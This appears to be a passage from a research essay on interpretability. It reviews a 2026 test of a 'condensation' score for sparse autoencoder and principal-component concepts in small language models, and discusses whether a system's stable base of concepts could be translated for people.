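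*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) applied the theory's scoring method to concepts drawn from small language models, up to GPT-2 Small. The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, principal components and, for comparison, random directions in the activations. The score measured how many bits the concepts saved compared with storing each word separately.

On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where one feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". Principal components did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words came first. The autoencoder used separate features for individual words, and each feature gave no information about most of the prompts.

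On random stretches of web text, none of the methods did much better than storing the words separately. Kirchner thinks this is because the test treated each word position as a question, and the fifth word of a random passage has no fixed role. Using phrases or clauses instead of word positions might reveal more shared concepts. The choice of variables affected which concepts the method could find, as it did with the photographs.

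Kirchner didn't test the theory's main claim, that two representations with good scores agree. One could test this by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their best concepts. Earlier researchers found that repeated training often gives different features, but they didn't select the autoencoders for a good condensation score.

### A stable base with temporary compounds

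Ruthenis's example of a triangular light bulb suggests a compromise between the single-model view and the construction view. A system could keep a stable base of concepts, such as "triangular" and "light bulb", and build compounds from them for particular tasks. Barsalou's students and the ARC-AGI-3 agents seem to have worked this way. A reporter could then translate the base once and work out each compound from its parts.

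That would work only if the system kept track of how it had made each compound concept. A network might instead represent "irreplaceable and easy to carry" with a single direction in its activations that doesn't reveal either of the original concepts.

The base can also change. Demski points out that condensation allows for new latents that the old concepts can't define, as when people came to explain water in terms of molecules. A system that learned such a latent while working on a task would have added to its base rather than only combining parts of it. The compromise therefore covers new groupings of old features better than new features.

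A base that is stable across one system's tasks might still be unfamiliar to people. The translation theorem would rule this out for natural latents if people and the system made the same predictions about the same variables. But people want to question a system like the vault's predictor largely because it can predict things they can't, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those predictions.
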